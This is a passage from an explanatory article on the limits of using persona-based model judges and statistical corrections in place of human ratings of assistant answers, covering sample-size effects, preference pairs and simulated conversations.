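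Uneven weights increase the number again, because the sampling error depends on the average squared weight. With the weights in the example above, that average is 1.25, which raises 490 to about 610. Making up for a sample with too few beginners would use up all the benefit of the persona ratings. This rough calculation ignores any help from the recorded traits, but it suggests that recruiting the right mix of people can help as much as adding persona ratings.

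### Errors that remain

Correcting the average rating doesn't correct preference pairs. If a developer subtracted 3.9 points from every predicted rating, the same answer would still win each comparison, and an assistant trained on those comparisons would learn the same mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues' method can also estimate medians, the amount of disagreement, or the average for a subgroup such as novice programmers. But each subgroup needs enough real ratings from its members, and the estimate wouldn't show which novices prefer which answer.

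Past ratings can help with individual labels, but mainly for similar questions. People who asked their partners about some statements became no better at predicting the rest, and model judges may have the same limitation. Among the ten annotators who completed both tasks in *PERSONAJUDGE*, the frequency of "neutral" answers was strongly correlated across the two tasks (0.73), but predictability was only weakly correlated (0.18). With only ten people, both figures are very uncertain.

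Both approaches also depend on which conversations the developer uses. If a simulated user supplies details that a real one would leave out, even a perfect correction only gives the rating people would give an unrealistically smooth conversation.

Real ratings also can't reveal mistakes that users miss, such as the miscalculated return on the investment fund, so the developer would still need someone to check the answers.
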